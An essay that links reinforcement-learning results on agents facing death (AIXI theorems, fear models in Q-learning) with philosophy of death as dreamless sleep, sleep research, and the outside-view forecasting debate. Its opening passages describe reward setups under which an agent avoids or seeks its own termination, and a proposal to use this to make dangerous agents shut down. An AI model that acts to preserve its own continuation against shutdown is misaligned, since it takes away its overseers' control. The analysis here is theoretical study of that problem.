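Two theorems follow for an agent that knows its environment exactly and has at least one action whose value isn't zero. If no reward is ever negative, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative and such an action is available, the agent takes it. Both hold because the fatal action is worth 0, so the choice depends only on whether staying alive is worth more or less than 0. Shifting the reward range from 0 to 1 down to −1 to 0 therefore turns an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it.

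Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards to make an agent shut itself down once it became capable enough to be dangerous. They acknowledge that an agent trying to destroy itself would also be a hazard.

Another of their results concerns agents that don't know how dangerous their environment is. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that its environment is safe or that it has a 10 per cent chance of dying at every step. As long as it survives, its beliefs change as follows:

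| Steps survived | Probability that the environment is risky | Estimated chance of dying at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

If the environment is risky, the true chance of dying stays at 10 per cent. Each survival is evidence that the environment is safe, and death, the only decisive evidence against this, leaves nobody to learn from it. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated chance of dying, given the actions it takes, approaches zero even in a risky environment.

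The agent's confidence is reasonable. If a large number of agents were split evenly between the two kinds of environment, only about one in 200 of those alive after 50 steps would be in the risky kind, though it would be just as confident as the others.

An agent that never takes risks gains no such confidence. If it can walk along a cliff or jump off, and it always walks, it learns nothing about jumping from surviving. It can become certain that it will go on living while still believing that a jump would kill it.

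### Warning signals for learning programs

A program that has learned to avoid a catastrophe may later forget what it learned. In 2016 this was a serious weakness of neural networks trained by Q-learning. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) explains that once such a program behaves well, catastrophes make up an ever smaller part of its training experience. Its estimates for states near a catastrophe then drift until it makes the same mistake again. Larger penalties don't help once the program has discarded the experiences that contain them.

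Their remedy was a second network, called a fear model, that predicts how likely a catastrophe is within a fixed number of steps. It trains on equal numbers of safe states and states that came shortly before a catastrophe, and it never discards the dangerous ones. The program then moves its value estimates towards

usual target − λ × F(s′)

where F(s′) is the predicted probability of catastrophe from the next state and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ at 40, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe lowers the target by 4.

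In one test, Lipton and colleagues used a game called Adventure Seeker, in which a player on a slope earns more the higher it stands but dies if it goes over the top. An ordinary program soon learned to turn back in time, but with further training it returned to climbing in every state and died again. All the programs with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs.

A fear model has to warn of danger early enough for the program to avoid it. In a task that involved balancing a pole on a moving cart, a model that detected danger only in the last five steps didn't help, because by then the pole was bound to fall. Looking 20 steps ahead worked much better. In three Atari games, programs with a fear model scored higher than ordinary ones. They also lost fewer lives than ordinary programs in Asteroids, but died about as often in Seaquest.

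The penalty reduces reward only slightly if good behaviour seldom leads near danger. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, λ is 0.5, and the best policy spends at most one step in 100 near a catastrophe. With an accurate fear model, the program loses at most 0.005 of average reward per step. But someone has to label the catastrophes, and the program must go through some of them before it can predict others. This is acceptable in a game that restarts, but useless for a learner that cannot recover from a catastrophe.

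Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to warn a simulated agent of a fatal danger before it first died. The agent had to find a goal on a pavement while seeing only part of its surroundings. Stepping into the street ended the attempt but carried no penalty. To imitate a parent's warnings, the researchers first trained a memory network on 38 examples of approaching the danger and 38 of moving in other directions, each three steps long. The agent then received a negative reward whenever its recent views resembled the dangerous examples closely enough to pass a threshold.

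They trained each version for 1,000 attempts of at most 150 steps and averaged five runs:

| Warning signal | Average length of an attempt, in steps | Average reward from the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 0 |
| Sequences, low threshold | 129 | 0.001 |
| Sequences, middle threshold | 135 | 0.000 |
| Sequences, high threshold | 108 | 0.001 |
| Single images | 61 | 0.000 |

Agents with the low and middle thresholds lasted somewhat longer than those without a warning but almost never reached the goal. Methods that start from a known good policy earn about 0.77 on this task. These rewards don't support Sanchez and colleagues' description of their agent as able to solve such environments. The results show only that a few dozen examples can make an agent avoid a danger for a little longer.

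The single-image version failed because its penalty never fell quite to zero. The agent lost reward at every step, so it learned to end its attempts early. The penalty was meant to keep the agent out of the street, but it made the street the better choice. A high penalty per step has the same effect in the example with the pit.

### How people and animals come to avoid death

People and animals avoid many deadly things without having died, partly because most dangers also cause lesser harm. A child who has fallen off a low wall can judge a higher one by analogy. But some dangers, such as the poisonous plants and fast roads that Sanchez and colleagues mention, may cause no pain until it is too late.

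Some fears seem to need little or no experience. In 1960 the psychologists Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk put animals and human babies on a board between a shallow drop and a deep one, both covered with strong glass. Chicks less than a day old stepped off on the shallow side and avoided the deep one, as did most of the babies. The chicks are stronger evidence for an inherited tendency, because the babies were at least six months old and could already crawl, so they might have learned from earlier falls.

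JoVE, a publisher of scientific videos, describes the theory of *preparedness*, which holds that humans evolved to readily fear things that often threatened their ancestors, such as heights, deep water and venomous snakes. Animals that kept back from edges left more descendants than those that fell, so natural selection could shape the behaviour of later generations even though the animals that died could not learn from their falls.

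Animals may inherit only a readiness to learn a fear, which they then acquire by watching others. Susan Mineka and Michael Cook found that laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys that weren't afraid of snakes became afraid after watching other monkeys react to snakes with fear. Cook and Mineka then edited videos so that the same frightened monkey seemed to be reacting either to a toy snake or to flowers. Monkeys that saw the snake video came to fear toy snakes, but those that saw the flower video did not come to fear flowers. None of these monkeys had been bitten or had seen another monkey bitten.

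Humans can also learn from words alone. In a 2001 experiment by Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues, people were told that they might receive a shock when they saw a square of a certain colour. They sweated more when it appeared, although no shock ever came. People can learn in this way about dangers that neither they nor their ancestors have met, such as electric cables or radiation. They can also learn false warnings, and someone who obeys a false warning will never find out that it was false.

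Copying others can also sometimes correct excessive caution. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* finds that simulated learners are most likely to fall into the hot stove trap when they give a lot of weight to recent results or nearly always choose whatever looks best, and argues that learners who also follow the majority can avoid it. For most risky options, someone in the group has tried again and done well, but nobody can do that with death.

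Inherited fears, other animals' reactions and spoken warnings contain information about what causes death, but none about the value of being dead, because natural selection would favour avoiding cliffs whatever death was like for those who fell. A person's fear of death may be strong and useful, but its strength does not measure how bad being dead is.

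## Dreamless sleep as a model of death

The fear of death does not show how bad being dead is, so people who want to judge this have looked for a familiar state to compare it with. Since ancient times, they have usually chosen a night of dreamless sleep.

The best-known version comes from Plato's *Apology*, which presents the philosopher Socrates on trial in Athens in 399 BC. The court has just sentenced him to death, and he tells the jurors who voted to acquit him that death is probably a good thing. Either the dead are aware of nothing, or the soul moves to another place, where he looks forward to questioning the heroes of the Trojan War. For the case in which awareness ends, he argues roughly as follows:

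1. If the dead are aware of nothing, being dead is like a night of dreamless sleep.
2. Anyone who compared such a night with the other days and nights of his life would find that few of them had been more pleasant. This is true even of the king of Persia, whom the Greeks thought of as supremely happy.
3. Therefore, if the dead are aware of nothing, death is a gain.

Socrates adds that all of time would then seem no longer than a single night.

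In his defence speech, before the verdict, Socrates had said that nobody knows whether death is good or bad. *Better Off Dead*, a conference paper, argues that Plato saw the contradiction and left it in to provoke discussion. The passages conflict less if Socrates is only arguing that every possibility is good, since he then doesn't need to know which one is true. But that argument requires him to consider every possibility, and Van Harten (2012), in *Socrates on Life and Death*, points out that he omits several that Greeks took seriously, including punishment after death, rebirth, and the shadowy existence that made Homer's Achilles prefer life as a hired labourer to ruling the dead. These omissions weaken his overall conclusion but don't affect the comparison with sleep, which applies only if awareness ends.

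### Plutarch and Lucretius

In *Consolatio ad Apollonium*, a letter to a grieving father, Plutarch draws a more cautious conclusion than Socrates. He argues that there is nothing bad in being asleep, so there is nothing bad in being dead. This would make death neutral, which is a gain only for someone whose life would otherwise be worse than neutral.

Plutarch also says that the deepest sleep is the sweetest, and he quotes Homer, who called Sleep and Death twin brothers. He takes Homer to mean that the two look alike. A sleeper and a corpse both lie still, but this is only a similarity to an onlooker. Plutarch comes closer to a relevant likeness when he mentions Homer's phrase "brazen sleep", which he takes to refer to the lack of feeling in death.

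The Roman poet Lucretius makes fuller use of the comparison in *De Rerum Natura*, written in the first century BC. He believed that the mind consists of particles and ends with the body. To mourners who say they will grieve for ever, he replies that if death is only sleep and rest, it gives no reason for endless grief. He argues that nobody misses himself or his life while asleep, and that the sleep could last for ever without the sleeper minding.

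Lucretius knows the comparison is imperfect. A man startled from sleep quickly recovers his senses, so the particles that produce sensation can't have strayed far. Death scatters them more widely, and nobody wakes from it. Lucretius treats never waking as if it only made the sleep deeper. He thinks the difference strengthens his case, because if sleep is nothing to the sleeper, death must be even less.

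Lucretius also compares death with the time before birth. Romans of his day felt no distress when Carthage went to war with Rome, because they didn't yet exist. He calls that time a mirror of the time after death and asks whether anything in it looks frightening. It is a better analogy than sleep in one respect, since it involves no living body. But nobody experiences the time before their own birth, so people can only infer what it was like, as they do with death.

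### What carries over from sleep to death

People have compared death to sleep to answer two questions: what being dead is like, and how good or bad it is to die. Someone could be sure that being dead is like nothing at all and still think dying is terrible because she would lose the rest of her life. In reinforcement learning terms, the first question is about the reward in a state, while the answer to the second also depends on what follows.

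| Feature | Dreamless sleep | Being dead, if awareness ends |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | None, or very little | None |
| A living body | Yes | No |
| Waking | Almost always | Never |
| Being refreshed | Usually | Never |
| Judging the state afterwards | The sleeper can | Nobody can |

Dreamless sleep and death share only a lack of awareness, but that is enough to support a limited conclusion. If dreamless sleepers don't suffer, and the reason is that they are aware of nothing, then the dead don't suffer either. This inference passes Bartha's test for analogies, since the link between awareness and suffering should hold in both cases despite the differences between them.

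Those differences matter much more to the conclusion that dying is good or harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) describes dying as losing the capacity for the activities by which a living thing maintains itself. A frozen embryo has stopped these activities but can start them again, so it is still alive. A dead animal has lost the capacity. To regain it, the animal would need something like an imaginary machine that put every molecule of its corpse back in place. A sleeper's body keeps up these activities all night, so in this respect sleep is less like death than being frozen is.

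The final row affects how much anyone can learn from the comparison. Socrates asks people to judge a dreamless night after thinking it over, which they can do only when awake. Someone who says she had a lovely sleep may be describing how pleasant it was to drift off or how well she felt in the morning. She can't be remembering how the dreamless part felt if she was aware of nothing during it.

### What waking adds

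The usual objection to Socrates is that people welcome sleep because they expect to wake from it. Separating a state's immediate value from the value of what follows makes the objection precise. Suppose an unconscious night is worth 0 in itself and the next day is worth 10, ignoring later days and discounting. Going to sleep is then worth 10, all of it from the next day. If the sleeper never wakes, the night is still worth 0 in itself, but she loses the 10.

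| What happens | Value of the night itself | Value of what follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wakes to a good day | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| She never wakes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She wakes to a bad day | 0 | −10 | −10 |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the value of a day this way. But they show how two nights that feel exactly the same can differ in value, as the two painful treatments did. Someone who has learned to value sleep at 10 and applies that estimate to death is off by 10.

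Part of the 10 may come from being refreshed. If a night awake would leave her with a day worth only 4, sleeping adds 6. She might think of that 6 as the pleasantness of sleep itself, although she enjoys it only the next day.

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, uses two cases to distinguish being unconscious from never waking. In the first, someone frozen for three hundred years and then revived would notice only a sharp break in her experience. Nagel thinks we shouldn't pity her, as long as she still has the same amount of conscious life. In the second, a person falls into a coma and dies twenty years later without waking. Nagel thinks almost everyone would consider this no better or worse than dying immediately.

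If the conscious life she has left is worth 100, being frozen and revived is worth 100, while the coma and immediate death are both worth 0. The length of the unconscious period does not change these totals.

Van Harten cites a study in which most healthy adults rated a coma as equal to death or worse. People who think this would find little comfort in hearing that death is a kind of permanent unconsciousness. But their answers may also reflect other worries, such as the burden on their families.

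Socrates can't avoid the objection by appealing to the possibility of waking. Van Harten points out that Socrates himself rules out waking when he describes the whole of time as a single night.

### A defence of Socrates

Jones (2016), in *Socrates' Bleak View of the Human Condition*, argues that the objection about waking misunderstands the comparison. On his reading, Socrates ranks people's lives against dreamless sleep because it is neutral, not because it is pleasant. If a person's life is worse than neutral, she is better off not living it, whether or not she wakes. In the table above, never waking is worse than waking to a good day but better than waking to a bad one.

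This makes the argument much stronger, but it also means Socrates considered his own life, and most other people's, worse than not existing. Jones accepts this. Socrates often says that happiness requires virtue, which he understands as knowledge of how to live, and he often denies having that knowledge.

Nicholas Smith, another scholar of Plato, replies that such knowledge comes in degrees, so a person with some of it could be somewhat happy. Jones answers that someone who can put up straight walls but can't lay a stable foundation doesn't end up with half a good house. Similarly, a person may need a good deal of wisdom before her life becomes even slightly happy.

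On Smith's own reading, Socrates mainly wants to comfort his friends by reminding them that people often look forward to losing consciousness in sleep, whatever their day has been like. Jones objects that this reading makes Socrates vulnerable again to the point about waking and turns his argument into an innocent exaggeration.

Van Harten sees no reason to think that Socrates had such a low opinion of his life. Socrates told the jury that his mission was to wake Athens, and that examining oneself and others is what makes life worth living. In Plato's *Crito*, set soon after the trial, a friend finds Socrates sleeping peacefully in prison and lets him sleep on. When Socrates wakes, he asks why his friend didn't wake him at once. Van Harten concludes that the praise of dreamless sleep is ironic. If even the king of Persia would be better off unconscious, the jurors should question whether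 his kind of life is the happiest.

Jones's reading stays closer to what Socrates says, while Van Harten's fits better with what Socrates said earlier in the trial. But even if Jones reads the argument correctly, it has a gap. Suppose that 300 days of a year are worth −1 each and the other 65 are worth 10 each. A neutral night is better than most of those days, as Socrates claims, yet the year is worth 350. To show that death is a gain, Socrates would have to add up the values of the days instead of counting how many fall below zero.

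He would also have to add up the value of the days still to come, because death can't take away days that have passed. Past days are only evidence about future ones, and research on affective forecasting suggests that people often expect misery to last longer than it does. If the value of the days ahead would add up to more than zero, the same reasoning makes death a loss.

### Epicurus and the deprivation account

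Epicurus, in *Letter to Menoeceus*, reaches the view that Lucretius later adopted, and he does so without mentioning sleep. His main argument is short:

1. Good and bad require awareness.
2. Death is the end of all awareness.
3. Therefore death is neither good nor bad for the person who has died.

Epicurus adds that death is never present while the person it is supposed to harm exists. He also thinks there is no reason to dread something that will cause no distress when it arrives. In his view, a wise person does not fear the end of life, but does not reject life either.

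Nagel agrees that the state of being dead contains nothing unpleasant, but he denies that this settles how bad it is to die. On the *deprivation account*, death is bad for the person who dies because of the good life it takes away. Cyr, in *Prenatal and Posthumous Nonexistence*, explains that death harms a person when it deprives her of good things she would have had if she had not died at that moment. This requires a comparison between two lives:

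harm of dying = value of the life she would have had − value of the life she had

Suppose a woman dies at 40 after a life worth 400 in total. If she would otherwise have lived to 80 and had a life worth 700, death has deprived her of 300. If the extra years would have lowered the total to 350, death has spared her a loss of 50. Jones's Socrates could accept this calculation, and would disagree with most people only about how good the remaining years would be.

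In the formula, being dead adds nothing to either total, however long it lasts. Nagel observes that Bach had more of the good of being alive than Schubert because he lived longer, but that Shakespeare hasn't suffered more from death than Proust, who died about three centuries later.

Nagel also uses unconsciousness to reject the common explanation that people fear death because they mistakenly try to imagine what being dead is like. Being totally unconscious is just as impossible to imagine from the inside, yet people who dread death don't usually dread unconsciousness, provided it doesn't take away much of their waking life. Nagel concludes that they must object to losing their lives. Lucretius and Nagel agree that being unconscious is harmless, but only Lucretius infers that death is harmless too.

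An Epicurean can reply that a loss isn't bad for someone who never feels it. Nagel answers with the case of a man whose friends betray him behind his back but always treat him politely. Most people would say the betrayal is bad for him even if he never finds out. The Epicurean might respond that the man is still alive and could find out, which is never true of the dead.

That response doesn't work for Nagel's other example, in which a brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the mental condition of a contented baby. A carer meets all his needs, and he doesn't mind his condition. Nagel thinks the man has suffered a terrible misfortune, although an ordinary baby in the same state has not, because the man has lost the life he would otherwise have led. An Epicurean can still insist that nothing bad has happened to the man, but many people would find that harder to believe than the claim that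 death is bad.

Lucretius also argues that a person has to exist at the time a misfortune happens to him. Nagel replies that the victim of death is the person who was alive, and that we can say exactly who he was and when he lived. The misfortune is that he will have no more life, and Nagel doesn't think it has to happen at a particular time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the timing of the harm as a separate problem, to which philosophers have given several answers.

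For Nagel, the most serious problem is deciding which lost possibilities count as misfortunes. The poet Keats, who died in his twenties, lost more than Tolstoy, who died at 82. Tolstoy also missed the chance to live to 800, but it isn't obvious that this was a misfortune. A mole isn't unfortunate to be blind, since blindness is normal for moles. Nagel answers that people experience their own future as open-ended, and that living longer could be good even though death is certain.

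We can't settle this with the formula, because the size of the loss depends on which alternative life we choose. Tolstoy lost a few years if we imagine that he had recovered from his last illness, but centuries if we imagine that he had never aged.

### Why late birth seems different from early death

The time before birth creates a different problem for the deprivation account. If death is bad because it shortens a good life, being born late should be bad for the same reason, yet hardly anyone regrets it. Cyr sets out the argument as follows:

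1. It isn't bad for a person that she did not exist before her life began.
2. Not existing before birth and not existing after death do not differ in any way that affects how bad they are.
3. Therefore death isn't bad for the person who dies.

In *Lucretius, Symmetry Arguments, and Fearing Death*, Warren (2001) separates two claims that readers often confuse. The first is that we felt no distress before we were born, so we will feel none after we die. The second is that we feel no distress now when we look back at that time, so we should feel none when we look ahead to death. Warren concludes from the tenses of Lucretius's verbs that Lucretius makes only the first claim. Defenders of the deprivation account can accept that claim, since it concerns only what being dead is like, but they have to answer the second.

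Nagel answers that a person could have died later but could not have been born much earlier, because anyone born much earlier would have been someone else. On this view, being born late doesn't take any life away from her. Cyr objects with the case of a fertilised egg that is frozen for several years before it thaws and develops. The person who grows from it could have been born earlier if someone had thawed it sooner. Nagel later admitted that his answer did not fully convince him.

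Frederik Kaufman tries to improve it by looking at personality. The same human being could perhaps have been born a century earlier, but she would have had different memories, values and attachments. He argues that people care about the life of someone with their own psychology, which death cuts short but an earlier birth would never have produced. But Cyr points out that people do sometimes wish for a very different life. Someone may wish she had been born to richer parents, even though this would have changed her personality.

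Anthony Brueckner and John Martin Fischer look instead at how people feel about the past and the future. They imagine a patient testing a drug that gives an hour of intense pleasure and then erases the memory of it. She wakes up, and a nurse tells her she either had the drug yesterday or will have it tomorrow. Most people in her position would hope the pleasure was still to come. If we care about future pleasures and are indifferent to past ones, it makes sense that we mind dying early but don't mind having been born late.

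Lucretius could accept that people have this preference but call it irrational. The value equation reflects the same preference, because it includes present and future rewards but not past ones. This is sensible for a learner choosing what to do, because no choice can change the past. But the patient has no choice to make, so the equation doesn't show that her hope is rational.

The philosopher Fred Feldman suggests accepting the symmetry and regarding late birth as bad too. Cyr finds this harder to believe than the Epicurean view of death, but Feldman's view is at least consistent. People who don't feel sad about having been born late may have no practical reason to think about it.

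### Whether dreamless sleep is really unconscious

All these arguments treat dreamless sleep as a state without awareness. But people can't observe their own unconsciousness. They infer it from remembering nothing, and they may have had experiences and forgotten them.

In *Immersive NREM2 dreaming preserves subjective sleep depth against declining sleep pressure*, Michalak, Marzoli and colleagues (2026) repeatedly woke 44 healthy adults over four nights in a laboratory, always from N2, a stage that makes up about half of a night's sleep. The participants recalled an experience after 432 of the 1,024 awakenings. After another 364, they felt that they had experienced something but couldn't say what. They reported no experience after the remaining 228.

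The researchers then asked people in this last group whether they had been completely unconscious or had felt a bare sense of being present or of time passing. Only about half of these reports described complete unconsciousness, which is roughly one in nine of all awakenings.

This proportion varies a good deal between sources. *Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia* reports that people describe having been unconscious after 58 per cent of awakenings from N2 and 77 per cent from N3, the deepest stage, but describe dreaming after 82 per cent of awakenings from REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. As REM sleep normally recurs through the night, a whole night without dreams is probably rare. The dreamless night that Socrates asks people to pick out may usually be one whose dreams they have forgotten.

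Even a report of complete unconsciousness during sleep doesn't prove that the sleeper experienced nothing. *Exploring the neural correlates of dream phenomenology and altered states of consciousness* notes that people may report fewer dreams from non-REM sleep because the brain fails to store memories of them. Indian philosophers debated a similar point long before sleep was studied in laboratories. According to *Consciousness Without Content*, the Advaita school holds that consciousness continues in dreamless sleep without being about anything, while the Nyaya school denies that such mental states are possible.

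How deeply people feel they have slept doesn't settle the question either. Michalak and colleagues found that people rated their sleep as shallowest after a bare sense of presence, and about equally deep after dreaming and after complete unconsciousness. Plutarch may be right that the deepest sleep is the sweetest, but sleep that felt deep could have been full of dreams. The study covered only N2 sleep, so the pattern may differ in other stages.

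These findings weaken Socrates' ranking of nights more than his claim about what death is like. If the nights people remember as dreamless contained faint or forgotten experiences, they aren't a reliable neutral point for ranking days. The claim that being dead feels like nothing is less affected, because Socrates already assumes the dead are aware of nothing. Sleep makes that assumption easier to picture, but no discovery about sleep could show that it is true.

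### General anaesthesia as an alternative

General anaesthesia may be a better model of death than sleep in two respects. Patients don't usually have it in order to wake refreshed, and shaking doesn't rouse them. But a patient under anaesthetic still has a living body and normally wakes up, and she may not be completely unconscious. *Evoked Alpha Power* looks for signs of *disconnected consciousness*, experience cut off from the surroundings as in a dream, during both anaesthesia and sleep. Some anaesthetic drugs also impair memory, so a patient who remembers nothing may still have experienced something.

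Anaesthesia is still a useful comparison because it shows that people sometimes value unconsciousness for what it spares them, as in Jones's reading of Socrates. Suppose that, for a patient, undergoing an operation awake is worth −50 and good health afterwards is worth 20. An anaesthetic raises the total from −30 to 20. If she never woke, the total would be 0, which is better than having the operation awake but worse than waking up healthy. She therefore has good reason to welcome unconsciousness during the operation without wanting it to be permanent.

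### How children understand the comparison

Young children may take the comparison with sleep literally. In 1948 the psychologist Maria Nagy described what Hungarian children aged 3 to 10 had told her about death. Many of the youngest thought it was a departure or a kind of sleep, and not final.

Later researchers divided the adult idea of death into several parts, including that death is permanent, happens to every living thing, and stops the body from working. In a 1984 review, Mark Speece and Sandor Brent concluded that most children in modern industrial societies understand these parts by about age seven, although the methods of questioning children differed across the studies they reviewed.

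Children may learn that death stops the body before they conclude that it stops the mind. In 2004 Jesse Bering and David Bjorklund showed children a puppet play in which an alligator ate a mouse. The children were more likely to say that the mouse's bodily needs had ended than that its feelings and wishes had. A child who thinks this way attributes to the dead some of the awareness of living creatures, which Epicurus thought death removes.

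People who work with bereaved children usually advise adults not to say that a dead person is asleep. They warn that a child may wait for the person to wake up, or become afraid of going to bed. This advice is plausible, but it rests mainly on experience with individual families. To find out how often the word "sleep" causes these problems, researchers would have to compare children who had heard different explanations of death.

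Adults who describe death as sleep automatically understand that the comparison doesn't include waking up. A child who doesn't yet know that death is permanent has no reason to exclude waking, especially since it is what she knows best about sleep.

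## Choosing between rival analogies

A child who waits for a dead person to wake up is making an inference that also appears in Plato's *Phaedo*, a dialogue set on the day of Socrates' execution. Socrates argues there roughly as follows:

1. Sleep and waking are opposites, and each comes from the other.
2. Life and death are also opposites, and death comes from life.
3. Therefore life comes from death, and the souls of the dead exist in Hades, the Greek underworld.

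In the *Apology*, Socrates relied on the sleeper's lack of awareness and left out that sleepers wake. Here he relies on the waking instead, so he has used sleep to illustrate both the end of awareness and its return.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and artificial intelligence, retells the scene in *The Outside View's Domain* (2008) as an argument between Plato and a stubborn critic called Phaecrinon. Phaecrinon points out that a candle burns low, goes out and doesn't light again the next day, and asks why life shouldn't be like that.

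Suppose another life would be worth 100. Someone who compares death to sleep expects a value of 100 after death, and someone who compares it to a candle going out expects 0. A learner who finds the two analogies equally close and averages them gets 50. That would be correct if there were an even chance of another life, but the equal resemblance doesn't show that there is.

Yudkowsky's Plato finds it self-evident that life is a cycle. A person is weak at birth, strong in adulthood and weak again in old age, just as the sun is weak at dawn, strong at midday and weak at dusk. But a bonfire also starts small, blazes and dies down, and then it stays out. The pattern fits both processes that repeat and processes that end for good, so it gives no reason to prefer either analogy.

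One reader of the dialogue suggested a better reason for Plato's comparison. A sleeper loses awareness and wakes as the same person, so a gap in awareness need not end someone's existence. Without neuroscience, the Greeks couldn't know how a sleeping brain differs from a dead one. This makes a return from death conceivable without making it likely.

### The outside view

Yudkowsky's Plato also offers a general defence, claiming that research has shown it is better to predict from the similarities between cases than to dwell on their differences. The research he has in mind compares two ways of forecasting.

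A forecaster who takes an *inside view* works from the details of the case, such as the plan, the likely obstacles and the steps still to come. A forecaster who takes an *outside view* looks at how similar past cases, the *reference class*, turned out. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that people tend to treat each problem as unique and therefore neglect past cases.

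*Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces their main example. In 1976, Kahneman was on a team writing a curriculum on judgement and decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, the members wrote down how much longer they thought they needed to finish a draft. Their estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how long other teams had taken from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average.

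The team carried on as before and finished about eight years later. Kahneman recalled in the McKinsey Quarterly that the education ministry had lost interest by then and nobody ever used the textbook. But people may retell the story because the forecast came true.

### The planning fallacy

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) tested the same tendency more carefully in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. The *planning fallacy* is the belief that one's own project will go to plan, despite knowing that most similar projects have run late.

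They first asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their honours theses, which were nearly complete. Four had still not submitted two semesters later. The other 33 had predicted an average of 33.9 days and took 55.5. The students had also predicted when they would submit if everything went as badly as possible, and more than half missed even that date.

Students made the same error with familiar chores. They expected to finish jobs such as cleaning a flat or mending a bicycle in an average of 5.0 days, but took 9.2. They were 70 per cent confident of meeting their predictions and met about 43 per cent of them. *Backward planning* notes that researchers have since found the bias in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks.

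Buehler and colleagues recorded students thinking aloud as they predicted when they would finish an assignment. Plans for the task made up 71 per cent of their thoughts, and past experiences only 7 per cent.

The researchers then gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. One group predicted their finishing time without any prompt. A second group first recalled when they had finished similar assignments. A third group recalled this and also described how they could end up finishing the new assignment at their usual time. The computer recorded when each student finished.

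| | No prompt | Recalled the past | Recalled it and applied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 5.5 days | 5.3 days | 7.0 days |
| Average time taken | 6.8 days | 6.3 days | 7.0 days |
| Average size of error, early or late | 1.8 days | 2.0 days | 1.9 days |
| Finished by the predicted time | 29% | 38% | 60% |

Remembering the past made little difference unless students connected it with the current task. Making that connection removed the bias but didn't make individual predictions more accurate. For example, if one prediction is two days too early and another is two days too late, the average error is zero, but each is still off by two days.

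Students said they usually finished assignments about 1.3 days before the deadline, but they finished this one nearly four days before it, so a student who had relied only on past experience would have predicted too late a finish. People who predicted when someone else would finish relied more on past experience, and they overestimated the time.

The inside view also contained useful information. Students who predicted that their theses would take longer tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77. The average time taken was about 1.6 times the average prediction, so a similar student who predicts 20 days should expect to take about 33. The studies therefore support using the record to correct a plan, but not ignoring the plan.

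### Why the record is informative about late essays

Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for projects like these. In *Planning Fallacy*, he advises people to ask how long broadly similar projects have taken and to disregard what seems special about their own. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he describes an experiment on Christmas shopping. People who had made detailed plans expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while those without detailed plans expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before.

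He compares such cases to drawing balls from a barrel. Someone who has drawn many balls knows roughly what the next will be like, provided it comes from the same barrel. One Christmas's shopping is about as similar to the next as any two earlier years' were to each other, and the same sorts of delay recur. Statisticians call cases *exchangeable* if their order makes no difference to what one should expect, and a comment on *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* proposes that exchangeability is what justifies an outside view.

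In Gershman and Niv's formula for an untried option, the estimate depends heavily on which past experiences are counted. Suppose someone's last 12 essays were all late. With b at 0.5 and ρ at 2, the probability that the next will be late is (12 + 1) / (12 + 2), or 93 per cent. For someone who has slept 10,000 times and woken every time, the formula gives a 99.99 per cent chance of waking from the next sleep.

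To apply that figure to death, one must multiply it by the probability that death belongs in the same barrel as sleep. If that probability is 2 per cent, all those mornings add only about 2 percentage points to the chance of waking from death. Another 90,000 mornings would add almost nothing, because they don't show whether death works the same way as sleep.

Phaecrinon similarly argues that after watching many people sleep for about eight hours, we can expect the next person to do the same, but we should be less sure about a cat and even less sure about death. Plato answers that a poor estimate may still be the best available. This is fair if the estimate comes with a measure of its uncertainty, as it does in Gaussian process regression for states far from the known ones.

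### Yudkowsky and Hanson on reference classes

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson have long disagreed about how widely the outside view applies, in a debate about the future of artificial intelligence, which no past case obviously matches. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) held that an outside view needs cases that are close to independent draws from a single distribution. He thought people usually choose looser analogies after they have decided what to conclude.

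Hanson replied that useful comparisons don't need such a strict condition. For example, one could collect past predictions of events that the forecaster called unprecedented and count how many came true. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who proposes this class of predictions already has a good idea of the result. He asked why Hanson hadn't chosen all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N.

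In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), Hanson built his own reference class from four occasions when growth suddenly became much faster, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He predicted another jump, after which the doubling time would be a week to a month. He expected the first to use the new technology to gain only a moderate advantage, since such advantages seemed to have shrunk with each jump. He warned that people would make excuses for treating the next jump as an exception, as they had for internet companies during the dotcom boom.

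Yudkowsky wrote his dialogue because that warning annoyed him. His Plato treats every difference between sleep and death as *special pleading*, an excuse for exempting one's own case from a rule. He compares citing such differences to a software manager saying his project will be on time because he has better programmers. Phaecrinon answers that a rule meant to restrain software managers shouldn't prevent philosophers from noticing that two processes work differently. If two people choose different reference classes and each thinks his own is self-evident, they can only accuse each other of ignoring the outside view.

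Yudkowsky later called this "reference class tennis". One person had dismissed predictions of transformative AI by grouping them with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly always been false. Hanson grouped AI with farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would group AI with the origin of life. Whatever happens, people will be able to say afterwards which class was right, but they need to know beforehand.

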